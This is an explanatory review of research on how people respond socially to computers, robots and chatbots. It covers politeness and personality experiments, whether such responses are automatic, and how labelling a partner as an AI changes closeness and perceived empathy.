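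These examples don't fit the explanation very well, because few people in 2003 talked to chatbots often enough to be tired of them, and few in 2021 had much experience with robots. It is easy to decide that a technology was familiar after learning that people did not respond to it socially. A simpler possibility is that the original effect was a fluke or was always much smaller than it looked. The replication cannot show whether the effect faded or was never there. It also took place in a different country and culture, and Dutch students may have found a lesson about American teenagers odd in ways that Stanford students did not.

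Heyselaar also suggests that people now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer would receive what they typed on the second, they may have been polite on both. The scores are compatible with this, since both groups in 2022 gave ratings close to those of the polite group in the original experiment. But a comparison across three decades and two countries is weak evidence, and nobody asked the participants what they had assumed.

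### Partial and ambiguous social responses

Other experiments suggest that people respond socially to computers, but less than to people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than a computer interviewer. This contradicts the claim that people treat computers just as they treat each other, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that they treat computers somewhat socially.

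It is also hard to tell which responses are social. Rubo and Neumann (2025), in *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, discuss Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. People report distress at being left out even when they know that a computer controls the other players. However, the questionnaire most often used to measure this distress includes items such as feeling frustrated during the game, and people might feel frustrated simply because they can't play. When an analysis left out that questionnaire, the measured effect of exclusion fell by half. People also show faster heartbeats and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol when they perform in front of a virtual audience, but difficult tasks with no social element can cause the same changes.

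Rubo and Neumann point out that politeness and similar habits are among the more superficial parts of social life. They suggest testing whether people can form lasting attachments to artificial agents or satisfy their need for company with them. Such tests would take much longer than a typical laboratory session.

### Feeling close to a language model

A large language model gives people far more to respond to than ELIZA or a 1990s tutoring program did. It can answer what someone has just said, remember it later in the conversation and maintain a consistent personality. If familiarity weakens social responses, these abilities might delay or prevent that weakening.

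In an early study from the Stanford programme, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues tested 48 people to see whether they preferred computers with personalities like their own, as people tend to with other people. The researchers needed only a few cues to make a computer seem dominant or submissive. They concluded that people responded to these personalities as they would to similar human ones.

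*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each had two text conversations, one with Pat and one with Alex, versions of the model with different personalities. They then rated six statements about each version, including "I felt that we are similar", "I felt that they understood me" and "I would chat with them again". The affiliation score was the average of these ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2.

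| Experiment | Two versions of the model | People analysed | Main result | Cohen's d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (October 2023) | Anxious or not anxious | 89 | The more anxious people were, the more their ratings favoured the anxious version | 0.57 (0.14 to 1.03) |
| 2 (August 2024) | Extroverted or introverted | 97 | The more extroverted people were, the more their ratings favoured the extroverted version | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.87) |
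| 3 (June 2025) | The participant's own personality or its opposite | 100 | People felt closer to the version with their own personality | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.78) |

The first two d values express correlations across people, while the third compares each person's two ratings, so it can't be compared directly with the first two. The third experiment is the most rigorous because the researchers registered its main prediction in advance. Participants completed a personality questionnaire, and the researchers then instructed the model to imitate either their scores on five traits or the exact opposite. Sixty-four percent of participants felt closer to the version that resembled them.

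But that version also sent many more positive messages than its opposite (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones. If most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, the opposite of their personality is a disagreeable chatbot, and they may dislike it for being disagreeable rather than for being different from them. Consistent with this, the more agreeable people were, the more they preferred their own version, and no trait predicted a preference for the opposite.

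The first experiment is less open to this objection. More anxious people gave the anxious version higher ratings (a correlation of 0.30), which a general preference for pleasant company cannot explain. Such a preference could explain why people on average felt closer to the version that wasn't anxious (d = 0.62). However, calmer people did not feel significantly closer to the calm version, and in the second experiment introverts did not feel closer to the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calmness and introversion are harder to convey in a short chat. The evidence that similarity itself matters therefore comes mainly from anxiety and extroversion.

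Participants' messages give some support to their ratings. In the first and third experiments, participants wrote more positively to the more positive version, but in the second, the tone of their messages did not differ between the two versions. Where the tone did differ, participants who answered worried messages with worried words may just have been staying on the subject.

The instructions may also have encouraged social answers. The researchers told participants in the first two experiments that the purpose was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. Weizenbaum similarly asked ELIZA's users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist. The researchers also told the model to write like a person chatting with a friend. A participant could rate Pat as similar to herself without thinking that anyone is there, as a reader might recognise herself in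 a character from a novel.

In experiments, people who knew they were talking to an AI consistently told its personalities apart and felt closer to some than to others after a short conversation. The experiments had no human partner for comparison, so they don't show whether these feelings were as strong as they would have been toward a person.

They also don't settle whether familiarity weakens the response. The effects were broadly similar in size from late 2023 to mid-2025, while many people were getting used to chatbots, but the experiments differed too much to reveal a trend. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likability each time. That chatbot predates current language models, and people may have lost interest because it had little new to say. A desktop tutor that repeats the same praise also becomes predictable,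 whereas a language model may not. To test this properly, researchers would have to follow new users of a current chatbot for months and compare them with people who already use it every day.

### What people say about the minds of machines

Rubo and Neumann also conclude that people typically credit machines with some agency but not with experience, and add that some people are uneasy at the idea of a machine that can feel.

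In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents and found that most attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. Attributions were higher among people who used it more often. The majority could include respondents who think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious, but the survey still contradicts the idea that nearly everyone regards a chatbot as an ordinary tool.

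People who used ChatGPT more often tended to see it as more conscious, which is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity made machines seem less like social partners. Using ChatGPT may make it seem more conscious because people see more of what it can do. People already inclined to see a mind in it may also enjoy it more and so use it more often. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

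Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Metzgar's first 15 participants all denied that current chatbots have a mind, but someone who denies this could still report a small possibility when given a scale. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look.

*Beyond human-likeness* presents evidence that a robot's sociability matters more than its human-likeness, partly from brain scans of 42 people playing rock, paper, scissors. As the researchers had predicted, activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) on both sides of the brain rose with the opponent's human-likeness. They then ranked the machine-like robot above the humanoid one, and the new order fitted the brain activity better. It also fitted participants' ratings of how fun, competitive and sympathetic each opponent was.

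The result is suggestive at best. The researchers chose the new order after seeing the ratings, and they found no significant difference between the two robots in any mentalizing region they examined. Those regions were also barely more active during the game than at rest, and sometimes less. Participants found the machine-like robot more fun and more competitive than the humanoid, but not more intelligent. "Mind attribution" here mostly means brain activity, which is an indirect sign of what people think. A study that made its prediction in advance and used robots designed to differ in sociability but not in appearance would be a much better test.

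The same participants also rated how close they felt to each opponent, to a close friend and to a human stranger. They felt closer to the human they had played against than to either robot. Their ratings for the two robots did not differ significantly from those for the stranger, but with 42 people this does not prove that the ratings were equal. The result may also reflect how distant people feel from strangers more than how close they feel to robots.

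### The gap between belief and behaviour

It interested Reeves and Nass that their participants appeared to protect a computer's feelings while knowing that it had none. Any social behaviour toward a machine is inconsistent with the belief that it is a mere tool, but many people who use chatbots do not hold that belief. They can thank a chatbot for understanding a problem and helping with it without believing that it feels anything.

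People can also often behave socially toward a machine without believing that it has a mind. They can feel that a chatbot is similar to them just because they recognise its way of talking. Someone who says that a machine has no feelings would contradict themselves by telling a white lie to spare its feelings, but the main evidence that people tell such lies is the politeness experiment, and Heyselaar did not find the same effect when repeating it with a much larger group.

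The gap between belief and behaviour is therefore probably smaller than researchers have often assumed, but finding out how much smaller would require measuring both in the same people. Castiello and colleagues describe their participants as fully aware that the AI had no mental life. Participants knew that it was an AI, but none of the six statements they rated was about whether it had a mind. Some of those who felt closest to Pat or Alex may have believed that it did.

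## Are social responses to machines automatic?

Reeves and Nass thought they were, writing that people respond socially to media "automatically and unconsciously". If so, it may seem that no amount of information about a machine will change how people respond to it. That expectation rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People know that their partner is a machine.
2. They respond to it socially anyway.
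3. A response that persists despite contrary knowledge is automatic.
4. Information about the partner therefore cannot remove the response.

Every step of the argument has a gap, and the largest is the assumption that a response must be automatic if it persists despite what people know.

### What people know and what they do

People can know that something is a machine and still believe that it has a mind. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) describes an experiment in which 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Afterwards, 89% said that a person could sell Robovie, but 60% said that it had feelings. When asked whether it was alive, 38% would not say yes or no. Someone who thinks that a robot is property but has feelings can hug it without contradicting her own beliefs.

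People can also know something without having it in mind. A user absorbed in a conversation may not be thinking about what a chatbot is, though she would answer correctly if asked. Her social response would then persist because she isn't using her knowledge, and reminding her might change the response.

Not everyone responds socially, either. Clark and Fischer report that 97% of Robovie's visitors returned its greeting and its offer of a handshake. A serving robot called Smooth had its greeting returned by 78% of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory by only 40%. Clark and Fischer conclude that responses can't be automatic if people differ in how willing they are to respond. This goes too far, since automatic responses can also vary from person to person, as ticklishness does, and someone who ignores a robot's greeting may still have felt an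 urge to answer. But the figures show that many people can leave a robot's greeting unanswered.

### Fast, effortless, unintended and hard to stop

Psychologists use "automatic" for four features of a response. A response is fast if it begins before the person has had time to think. It is effortless if a second task doesn't disrupt it. It is unintended if the person wasn't trying to produce it, and hard to stop if it continues even when the person tries to suppress it. These features don't always occur together.

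| Example | Fast | Effortless | Unintended | Hard to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a word someone says in your own language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A skilled typist typing "the" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lying awake worrying about an exam | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thanking a cashier out of habit | Yes | Yes | Often | No |

A user who thanks a chatbot every evening may be doing so out of habit, as she does with cashiers. Her thanks would then be automatic in three senses, but she could still stop if she had a reason to.

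A single response can also combine several of these processes. Clark and Fischer point out that fluent speakers understand speech automatically, whereas imagining a scene from a written description takes time and some control. A person who hears a robot say "Cheers!" understands the word automatically but can choose whether to raise a glass.

People may sometimes mentalize without intending to. Nijhof, Brass and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Mentalizing Ability*, showed 28 adults animations in which the cartoon character Buzz Lightyear saw a ball roll behind a screen. The ball sometimes moved while he was away. When the screen fell, participants pressed a key if the ball was there. They were slower when neither they nor Buzz had expected the ball than when only Buzz had expected it. The pattern was similar whether the occasional test questions were about Buzz's beliefs or the colour of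 his cap. After the version about the cap, none of the 28 reported having tracked his beliefs.

A simpler explanation is the timing of another key press. Participants also had to press a key when Buzz left, about 5 seconds into the film when only he expected the ball and about 10 seconds in when nobody did. Pressing the key later may have slowed their next key press. Even if they were tracking Buzz's beliefs, the experiment shows only that they did so without being asked, not that they couldn't have stopped.

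### An illusion that survives knowledge

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example of a response that knowledge does not change. Two lines are the same length, but one has arrowheads at its ends that point outward, and the other has fins that open outward, like the tail of an arrow. The line with the fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and found them equal.

In the gaze-cueing experiments of 2012, people followed a robot's eyes quickly and seemingly without intending to, but most of the effect depended on whether they believed that a person controlled the eyes. If social responses to machines worked like the illusion, telling people what a partner is would make no difference. Only a few milliseconds of the effect remained whatever people believed, and only that part resembles the illusion.

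Clark and Fischer give an example that is closer to the Müller-Lyer illusion. Smooth's voice comes from loudspeakers in its ears, but people hear it as coming from its mouth, just as they hear a ventriloquist's dummy speak. But this illusion is about where a sound comes from, and people can experience it without treating the machine as a companion.

Information may change what people do even if it can't change how something seems to them. A carpenter who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion will trust a ruler and cut both pieces of wood to the same length. Similarly, a chatbot may go on seeming warm to someone who has decided not to confide in it.

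### Habits, corrections and aliefs

Nass and Moon explained social responses to computers as overlearned habits. People have practised social rules all their lives, and a cue such as a voice can set off a rule before they consider whether it applies. In a 1997 experiment that Clark and Fischer describe, a computer taught people facts in either a male or a female voice. People thought the computer knew more about technology than romance when it had a male voice, and more about romance than technology when it had a female voice, though few of them can have believed that the computer had a sex.

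Nass and Moon called such responses "mindless", meaning that people follow a familiar script and overlook the facts that make it inappropriate. Their theory, which did most to popularise the word "automatic", therefore gives reason to expect that reminding people of those facts will sometimes weaken the response.

Other researchers propose that people make a quick social judgment by default and correct it later if they have the time and motivation. Van Overwalle and Vandekerckhove (2013), in *Implicit and explicit social mentalizing*, developed a model of this kind for judgments about people. Their best evidence is the timing of brain responses, recorded by EEG while volunteers read sentences about someone's behaviour. Some volunteers were told only to read carefully, and others to work out the person's goal or character. In both groups, after about 250 milliseconds, brain responses began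 to differ between words that fitted the implied goal and words that did not. For character traits, this took about 600 milliseconds.

In fMRI studies, deliberate judgments activated additional brain regions, which is consistent with people checking their first impression. Van Overwalle and Vandekerckhove acknowledge having no direct evidence that this extra activity reflects correction. People who were told only to read may also have made some deliberate judgments. All of these experiments concerned responses to people, so they don't show that machines trigger the same default.

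The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people start by treating a non-human thing as human-like, then revise this judgment if they know enough about how it works. They also proposed that loneliness or a need to make sense of the thing's behaviour can lead people to keep seeing it as human-like. Złotowski and colleagues proposed a similar two-stage model for robots in 2018, with a fast, intuitive stage and a slower, reflective one.

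*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence against such a default. In earlier experiments by the same group, participants read that an agent had chosen one of two objects on a table. The objects then swapped places, and participants predicted which one the agent would choose next. Predicting the same object in its new place suggests that the participant thought the agent wanted that object. Participants made this prediction much more often for a human than for a computer or a robot, even a human-like robot. They credited the robot with more of a goal only after paying close attention to a series of its choices.

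In a related study, people who answered quickly distinguished humans from machines more sharply than people who answered slowly. If treating machines as human-like were the default, the quick responders should have distinguished them less sharply. But participants chose their own pace, and the quick responders may have differed from the slow ones in other ways, such as how confident they were about machines.

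Further thought doesn't always shift people's judgments of machines in the same direction. In two experiments by Baker and colleagues, people who felt more conflict between their ideas attributed more of a mind to a robot they had watched on video. In an earlier experiment, people worked alongside a robot that plainly could not perceive its surroundings, and those who felt more conflict were less inclined to see computers as having intentions. These are correlations, but they suggest people revise their first judgment up or down depending on what the machine seems able to do.

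In 2008, the philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced a different idea, which she called "alief". An alief is an automatic, habitual reaction to how something appears, and it can conflict with what a person believes. Someone on a glass walkway high above a canyon believes that the glass will hold but still trembles. She has no mistaken judgment to correct. Similarly, someone might fully believe that a robot feels nothing but still hesitate to hit it when it whimpers.

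The best evidence for aliefs comes from cases like the walkway, where the belief is firm and the reaction is strong. The concept describes such cases well, but it is less clear whether it explains them. To show that an alief is behind a social response to a machine, researchers would need evidence that the response follows cues such as a voice or a whimper and hardly changes with what people believe, a test that gaze following mostly fails.

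### Useful predictions and make-believe

Some social responses may persist because they are useful. Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman, in a reply published with Clark and Fischer's article, give the example of a pedestrian at a crossing who wonders whether a driverless car has seen her and intends to stop. She is taking the intentional stance, and knowing that the car is a machine gives her no reason to abandon it. Dennett's chess player likewise has no reason to stop asking what the computer is trying to do.

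Ziemke and Thellman reviewed 155 studies of people attributing mental states to robots. They report that doing so can make robots easier to predict and explain, which is the best evidence that people do it because it is useful. It can also be mentally tiring. If usefulness is the reason, people should stop when they find a better way to predict the machine. But usefulness can't easily explain why someone would feel sorry for a broken robot, because pity doesn't help predict what the robot will do.

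Clark and Fischer think that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character. They compare it to a Kermit puppet, in which people can attend to the cloth, the prop made to look like a frog, or the talking frog called Kermit. People can play along with Kermit while knowing that someone is moving the cloth. Similarly, a film audience grieves for a character without believing that the actor has suffered a loss. On this account, greeting a robot does not conflict with knowing that it is a machine.

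Their best evidence is how easily people change perspective. When the robot Smooth said "Cheers!", a Danish woman lifted her glass and answered, although the robot had no arms. A moment later she was talking about it to her friends in Danish, a language it had not used, which would have been rude in front of a human waiter. People also differ in whether they play along. In one experiment, a robot dog asked participants how they were before they guided it along a route. One paused for two seconds and said "Go straight," while some others asked how it was in return.

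The journal published 29 replies, and several argue that robots are unlike plays. Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar point out that people frightened by a film don't flee the cinema, but soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with. Soldiers may have had practical reasons to save a valuable machine, though they have also held a funeral for one. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest that people can keep the machine and the character apart in thought but sometimes not in feeling. That change makes the depiction account hard to distinguish from Gendler's.

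Alexander Eng, Yam Kai Chi and Kurt Gray compare robots to actors in a haunted house. Visitors know that the werewolf is an actor but still scream when it chases them. Clark and Fischer reply that depictions can cause real emotions and behaviour, and mention that Clark sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. Their reply is fair, but the shout sounds unintended. The depiction account can explain why a response doesn't contradict a person's beliefs, but the response may still be automatic in some respects.

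Other replies question whether people know they are looking at a depiction. Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross note that everyone knows a puppet has a puppeteer, but it is often unclear who or what controls a robot. Yochanan Bigman, Nicholas Surdel and Melissa Ferguson add that some people have fallen in love with artificial agents or believed an AI was sentient. Those people weren't pretending. Today's chatbot users probably include some who play along with a character, some who believe they have met a mind, and many who haven't thought about it.

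Asking people may not settle whether their social responses are automatic. In *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, Rueben (2023) warned that people's reports of how they think about robots may be incomplete or inaccurate. Christoph Bartneck objected that the depiction account had too many parts to test easily, and that no experiment had yet shown it to make better predictions than its rivals.

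### Predictions that separate the explanations

The accounts differ on how people should respond to machines when they are busy with a second task, and on what should weaken the social response. Their supporters have not spelled out all of these predictions, and the ones about a second task are the least certain.

| Explanation | While a second task occupies attention | What should weaken the response |
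|---|---|---|
| Overlearned habit | It continues or grows | Attention to the facts that make the social rule inappropriate |
| Quick default, later corrected | It grows, because correction takes effort | Time to think, and knowledge of how the machine works |
| Alief | The feeling continues, and people find it harder to override | Removing the cue, or long experience, but not information alone |
| Useful intentional stance | It may shrink, because predicting choices takes effort | A better way to predict the machine |
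| Depiction | It may shrink, because make-believe takes imagination | A request to stop playing along, or a fault that draws attention to the machinery |

### Experiments with a second task

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, tested how keeping people mentally busy affects the way they interpret a robot's behaviour. In four online experiments, participants saw sets of three pictures of iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, and chose the better of two descriptions. One was mentalistic, such as that iCub understood that a girl wanted the ball, and the other was mechanistic, such as that iCub tracked her hand movements.

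In the first experiment, 79 participants saw one description, then another, and could keep the first or change to the second. They took longer to change from a mentalistic description to a mechanistic one than to keep the mentalistic one. When the mechanistic description came first, changing took about as long as keeping it.

In the other three experiments, each with 72 people, participants also had to remember a simple or complex pattern of black and white squares. The researchers varied when participants had to keep the pattern in mind.

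| Experiment | When people had to remember the pattern | Speed of mentalistic choices with a complex pattern | Effect of the complex pattern on which description people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | While viewing the robot and choosing | 207 milliseconds faster than mechanistic choices | None found |
| 3 | Only while choosing | No significant difference | None found |
| 4 | Only while viewing the robot | 403 milliseconds faster than mechanistic choices | Slightly more mentalistic choices (p = 0.044) |

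With a simple pattern, speed did not differ significantly in any of the three. Spatola and colleagues concluded that people interpret a robot's behaviour in mental terms by default while they are first making sense of it, and that a mechanistic interpretation takes more effort. They did not claim that people can't control the default.

The results weakly support the idea that people form a mentalistic impression by default and then correct it. If correcting it takes spare attention, keeping people busy should change which description they choose as well as how quickly they choose it. Their choices changed only in the fourth experiment, and only slightly. When the researchers reanalysed that experiment with a score that combined speed and choice, the effect of the complex pattern was no longer significant.

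The type of second task may also matter. Remembering a pattern of squares uses visual memory, which people also need to judge whether a robot tracked someone's hand. They may need less of it to judge whether the robot understood what the person wanted, because that description sums up the whole scene. The complex pattern could therefore have made the mechanistic description harder to check without making anyone more inclined to see a mind. Having participants remember a string of words instead would help separate these explanations.

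The experiments also do not show that people think in mental terms unprompted, because participants had to choose between two ready-made descriptions. They did not include a human for comparison, partly because it is hard to write sensible mechanistic descriptions of a person.

### Time pressure, suppression and long exposure

Spatola and colleagues did not test snap judgments, since participants in the last three experiments had to wait three seconds before answering. Researchers could test the effect of time pressure by randomly assigning people to answer either within about a second or after a delay. Those with the short deadline should distinguish less between a human and a robot if people see machines as human-like by default, and more if Baker and colleagues are right that people often start with a sharp distinction.

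The most direct way to test whether a social response is hard to stop would be to ask people to suppress it. Researchers could tell participants to treat a chatbot purely as software and pay them for every conversation without thanks, apologies or small talk. The researchers would also measure a response that is harder to control, such as how closely participants' moods followed the chatbot's tone. If participants stopped thanking the chatbot but their moods still followed its tone, they could stop one response but not the other, and "automatic" would be a poor description of the two together.

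Adding a second task would show whether it takes effort to stop thanking a chatbot. If people held back their thanks when they could concentrate but slipped when they had to remember a long number, thanking would be a habit they can control with effort. If they did equally well in both cases, they had probably been thanking the chatbot by choice.

Researchers have more evidence about long exposure, but it is mixed. According to Spatola and colleagues, one of the most common results in long-term studies is that people lose interest in a robot as its novelty wears off. They assume that people also come to see less of a mind in the robot, but people can get bored with someone without doubting that she has a mind. In the week-long experiment with the toy robot Cozmo, empathy did not clearly change in either direction.

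Clark and Fischer describe a different kind of evidence, a study of online forum posts by owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. One owner considered Aibo part of the family, and another cared about him "as a pal". Yet 75% of the posts also used words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy", so the owners evidently stayed attached despite plenty of experience of Aibo as a machine. Owners who had lost interest would have been less likely to post, so the study can't establish how common such attachment was. It also can't show that the owners were unable to stop, because they may have enjoyed the attachment and not wanted to.

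### What brain activity can add

Activity in the mentalizing network while someone talks to a robot does not show that the response was unintended or that the person couldn't have stopped it, because the same regions are active when people deliberately work out what someone wants. Even a very early EEG response shows only that some process began quickly. Cross and Ramsey point out in *Mind Meets Machine* (2021) that machines designed to look or behave like people unsurprisingly engage some of the same brain systems that people do, and that brain activity may not reveal how a person will feel or behave towards a robot.

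Hortensius and Wiese (2023), in *A neurocognitive view on the depiction of social robots*, consider evidence about the brain crucial to understanding how people see robots. Such evidence can help show whether social responses are automatic if researchers give participants the right instructions. In one experiment cited by Van Overwalle and Vandekerckhove, people took in social information about others while memorising a number. Their TPJ and mPFC were less active than when they simply watched or tried to empathise. Mentalizing therefore seems to take some effort even when the other party is human, so it is unlikely to be effortless with a machine. However, memorising the number also increased activity in regions for memory and control, including the precuneus, so a second task can make scans harder to interpret.

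A scan could also help test suppression. Participants would have the same conversation with a chatbot twice, once without instructions and once while trying to treat it as software. If they stopped thanking it but activity in the TPJ stayed the same, they might still be mentalizing. The activity might also reflect the effort of following a conversation, so the researchers would need to compare it with activity while participants read equally demanding text not addressed to them.

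## When does learning that a partner is an AI change how people treat it?

Participants in the politeness and personality experiments knew from the start that their partner was a machine, but people outside the laboratory don't always know. Someone who texts a clinic may assume that a person is answering. Learning otherwise could change how she feels about the replies and how much effort she puts into her own.

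In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that mistaking a chatbot for a human can be common. They analysed a trial in which 92 American women exchanged text messages about heart attacks with a chatbot whose lines the researchers had written by hand. It introduced itself as HeartBot but never said it was an AI. When later asked whether they had texted a human or an artificial agent, 31 of the women (34%) chose the human. Those who had used chatbots before were about as likely to make this mistake as those who had not.

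The 34% is a rough figure. The women answered four to six weeks after a conversation that averaged 13 minutes, so some may have been guessing. They had also dealt with human staff, who gave them the number to text. The women who thought HeartBot was human rated its messages more human-like than the others did (5.7 compared with 4.9 out of 7), but they gave both answers in the same survey, so either judgment could have influenced the other.

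Nearly everyone who reads a single piece of AI-written text can mistake it for a human's. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 94.4% of people who read messages by a language model thought a human had written them, almost the same share as for messages that humans had written. Nearly all the readers of the AI messages would have learned something new from a label identifying the author as an AI.

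### Cooperation and sales in 2019

Two experiments from 2019 suggested that people cooperate less with a partner, and buy less from it, when they know it is an AI. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. Bots elicited more cooperation than human players did when participants believed the bots were human, but not when participants knew they were bots. Luo and colleagues studied real sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when its identity was not disclosed, but disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80% and made customers more curt.

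These results shaped later debate about disclosure, but both predate the chatbots most people now know. The sales calls followed a tight script, and customers may hang up on automated calls because they expect them to waste their time. In the game, exploiting a bot takes points from no one, so cooperating less with it does not necessarily show prejudice. Suzuki and colleagues argue that hiding a chatbot's identity to gain this kind of advantage is no longer ethical.

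### Getting close to a stranger in fifteen minutes

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling a partner as human or AI affects the start of a friendship. They adapted the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. In it, two people answer the same series of increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers as they go.

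The 492 participants were students aged 18 to 35, recruited in Germany in 2024. Each answered eight questions by text and read a partner's answer after each one. Some had small-talk questions and others had "deep-talk" questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, but a virtual waiting room and random delays made the exchange seem live. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory. For the AI answers, the researchers asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six students and reply as them.

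Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to largely overlapping. In the first experiment, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). After small talk, closeness ratings were higher for the real students (4.33 compared with 3.82), but not significantly.

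The AI-written answers may have created more closeness because they seemed more open. Kleinert and colleagues used software to measure the share of words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human answers 32.3, and participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (a correlation of 0.24). Participants' own answers also scored slightly higher when they read the AI's answers, but this was not significantly related to how close they felt.

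The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. There were only six partners of each kind, and the AI's characters scored much higher, so the correlation may only reflect the fact that people felt closer to those characters, for whatever reason. Unlike the language model, which could invent treasured memories without risking embarrassment, the real students also had reason to be guarded. They wrote their answers in a room with other participants, one of whom would later read them.

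### What the label changed

For the second experiment, Kleinert and colleagues took the 164 people who had answered deep-talk questions and added 170 more who were told that their partner was an AI. Half of these new participants actually read the real students' answers. The table shows average closeness. The figures in the bottom row are approximate and are derived from the published averages for each label and each source.

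| What participants believed | Answers by real students | Answers by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The partner was human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| The partner was an AI | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |

Overall, the AI label reduced closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 (p = 0.028), about a quarter of a standard deviation. The test of whether the label affected AI-written answers differently from the real students' answers was not significant (p = 0.155), although in the table the label seems to remove the AI's advantage and barely affect the real students. The paper's full title similarly says that AI does better "only when labelled as human". The experiment supports a general reduction in closeness from the AI label much better than it supports a special reduction for AI-written answers.

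Participants also rated closeness after three warm-up questions about name, age, home and studies. From then until the end, it rose by 1.03 points with a partner labelled as an AI and 1.21 points with one labelled as human. More than half of the final 0.45-point gap therefore existed before the first deep question. The AI label seems to have reduced initial closeness more than it slowed its later growth.

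The experiment may overstate the effect of labelling an ordinary chatbot as an AI, because the partner claimed to have a human past. Participants who expected an AI read that their partner was 25 and studying at university, and then read about its memories and friendships. Some may have found this strange, as one of Metzgar's participants did.

People also wrote about 8% less to a supposed AI (about 182 words in total, compared with 198), though software measured their answers as just as personal. Kleinert and colleagues see the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation. People who wrote more felt closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.26), but either could have caused the other. People may also add a sentence or two out of politeness when they think a stranger is waiting. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a game for real money, which would have been a better test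 of whether the label changed behaviour, but nearly half the participants sent their partner the maximum amount, and the results were too uniform to use.

### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe an emotionally difficult situation. Each received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person, with a label that sometimes misstated its source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

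According to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, the two effects were similar in size and roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) adds that people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. The human writers had no training, and they gave more practical suggestions and less emotional support than the AI did. The accurately labelled AI therefore matched a well-meaning stranger, a lower standard than a close friend or a counsellor. People who felt more positive about AI marked its replies down less.

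In another experiment, the quality of the reply mattered much more than the label. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply. The 1,454 participants imagined they were the patient and rated one reply for empathy from 1 to 5.

| What participants believed | Replies by physicians | Replies by ChatGPT |
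|---|---|---|
| A physician wrote the reply | 2.58 | 3.65 |
| A chatbot wrote the reply | 2.33 | 3.30 |

The chatbot label lowered ratings by about 0.3 points, whereas switching from a physician's reply to ChatGPT's raised them by about 1.0. When both were correctly labelled, ChatGPT's replies were therefore still rated higher than physicians' replies. Trained coders judged the physicians' replies to be more rushed and less reassuring, which is understandable on a public forum, so the comparison may not apply to a patient's own doctor.

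The groups in this experiment also ended up uneven. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed several checks, including naming the supposed author correctly. That left 978 people who had seen the physician label and 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the groups started at about the same size, the checks excluded about three in five of the people who saw the chatbot label, compared with one in five of the others. Many people may have overlooked the chatbot label or not believed it. The results describe the people who accepted the label, who could be a minority in everyday use.

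### The same words from a person and from an AI

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, the largest set of evidence on labels and empathy. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies that the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. They rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect appeared with short and long replies, different response delays and several language models.

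The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, as one would expect if people doubt that machines can feel.

The effort a person makes to offer sympathy may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes the idea that people value empathy partly for the time, attention and emotional energy it takes. A long message from a friend at midnight shows that the friend chose to stay up and write it. An AI label on the same message tells the recipient that nobody made that effort.

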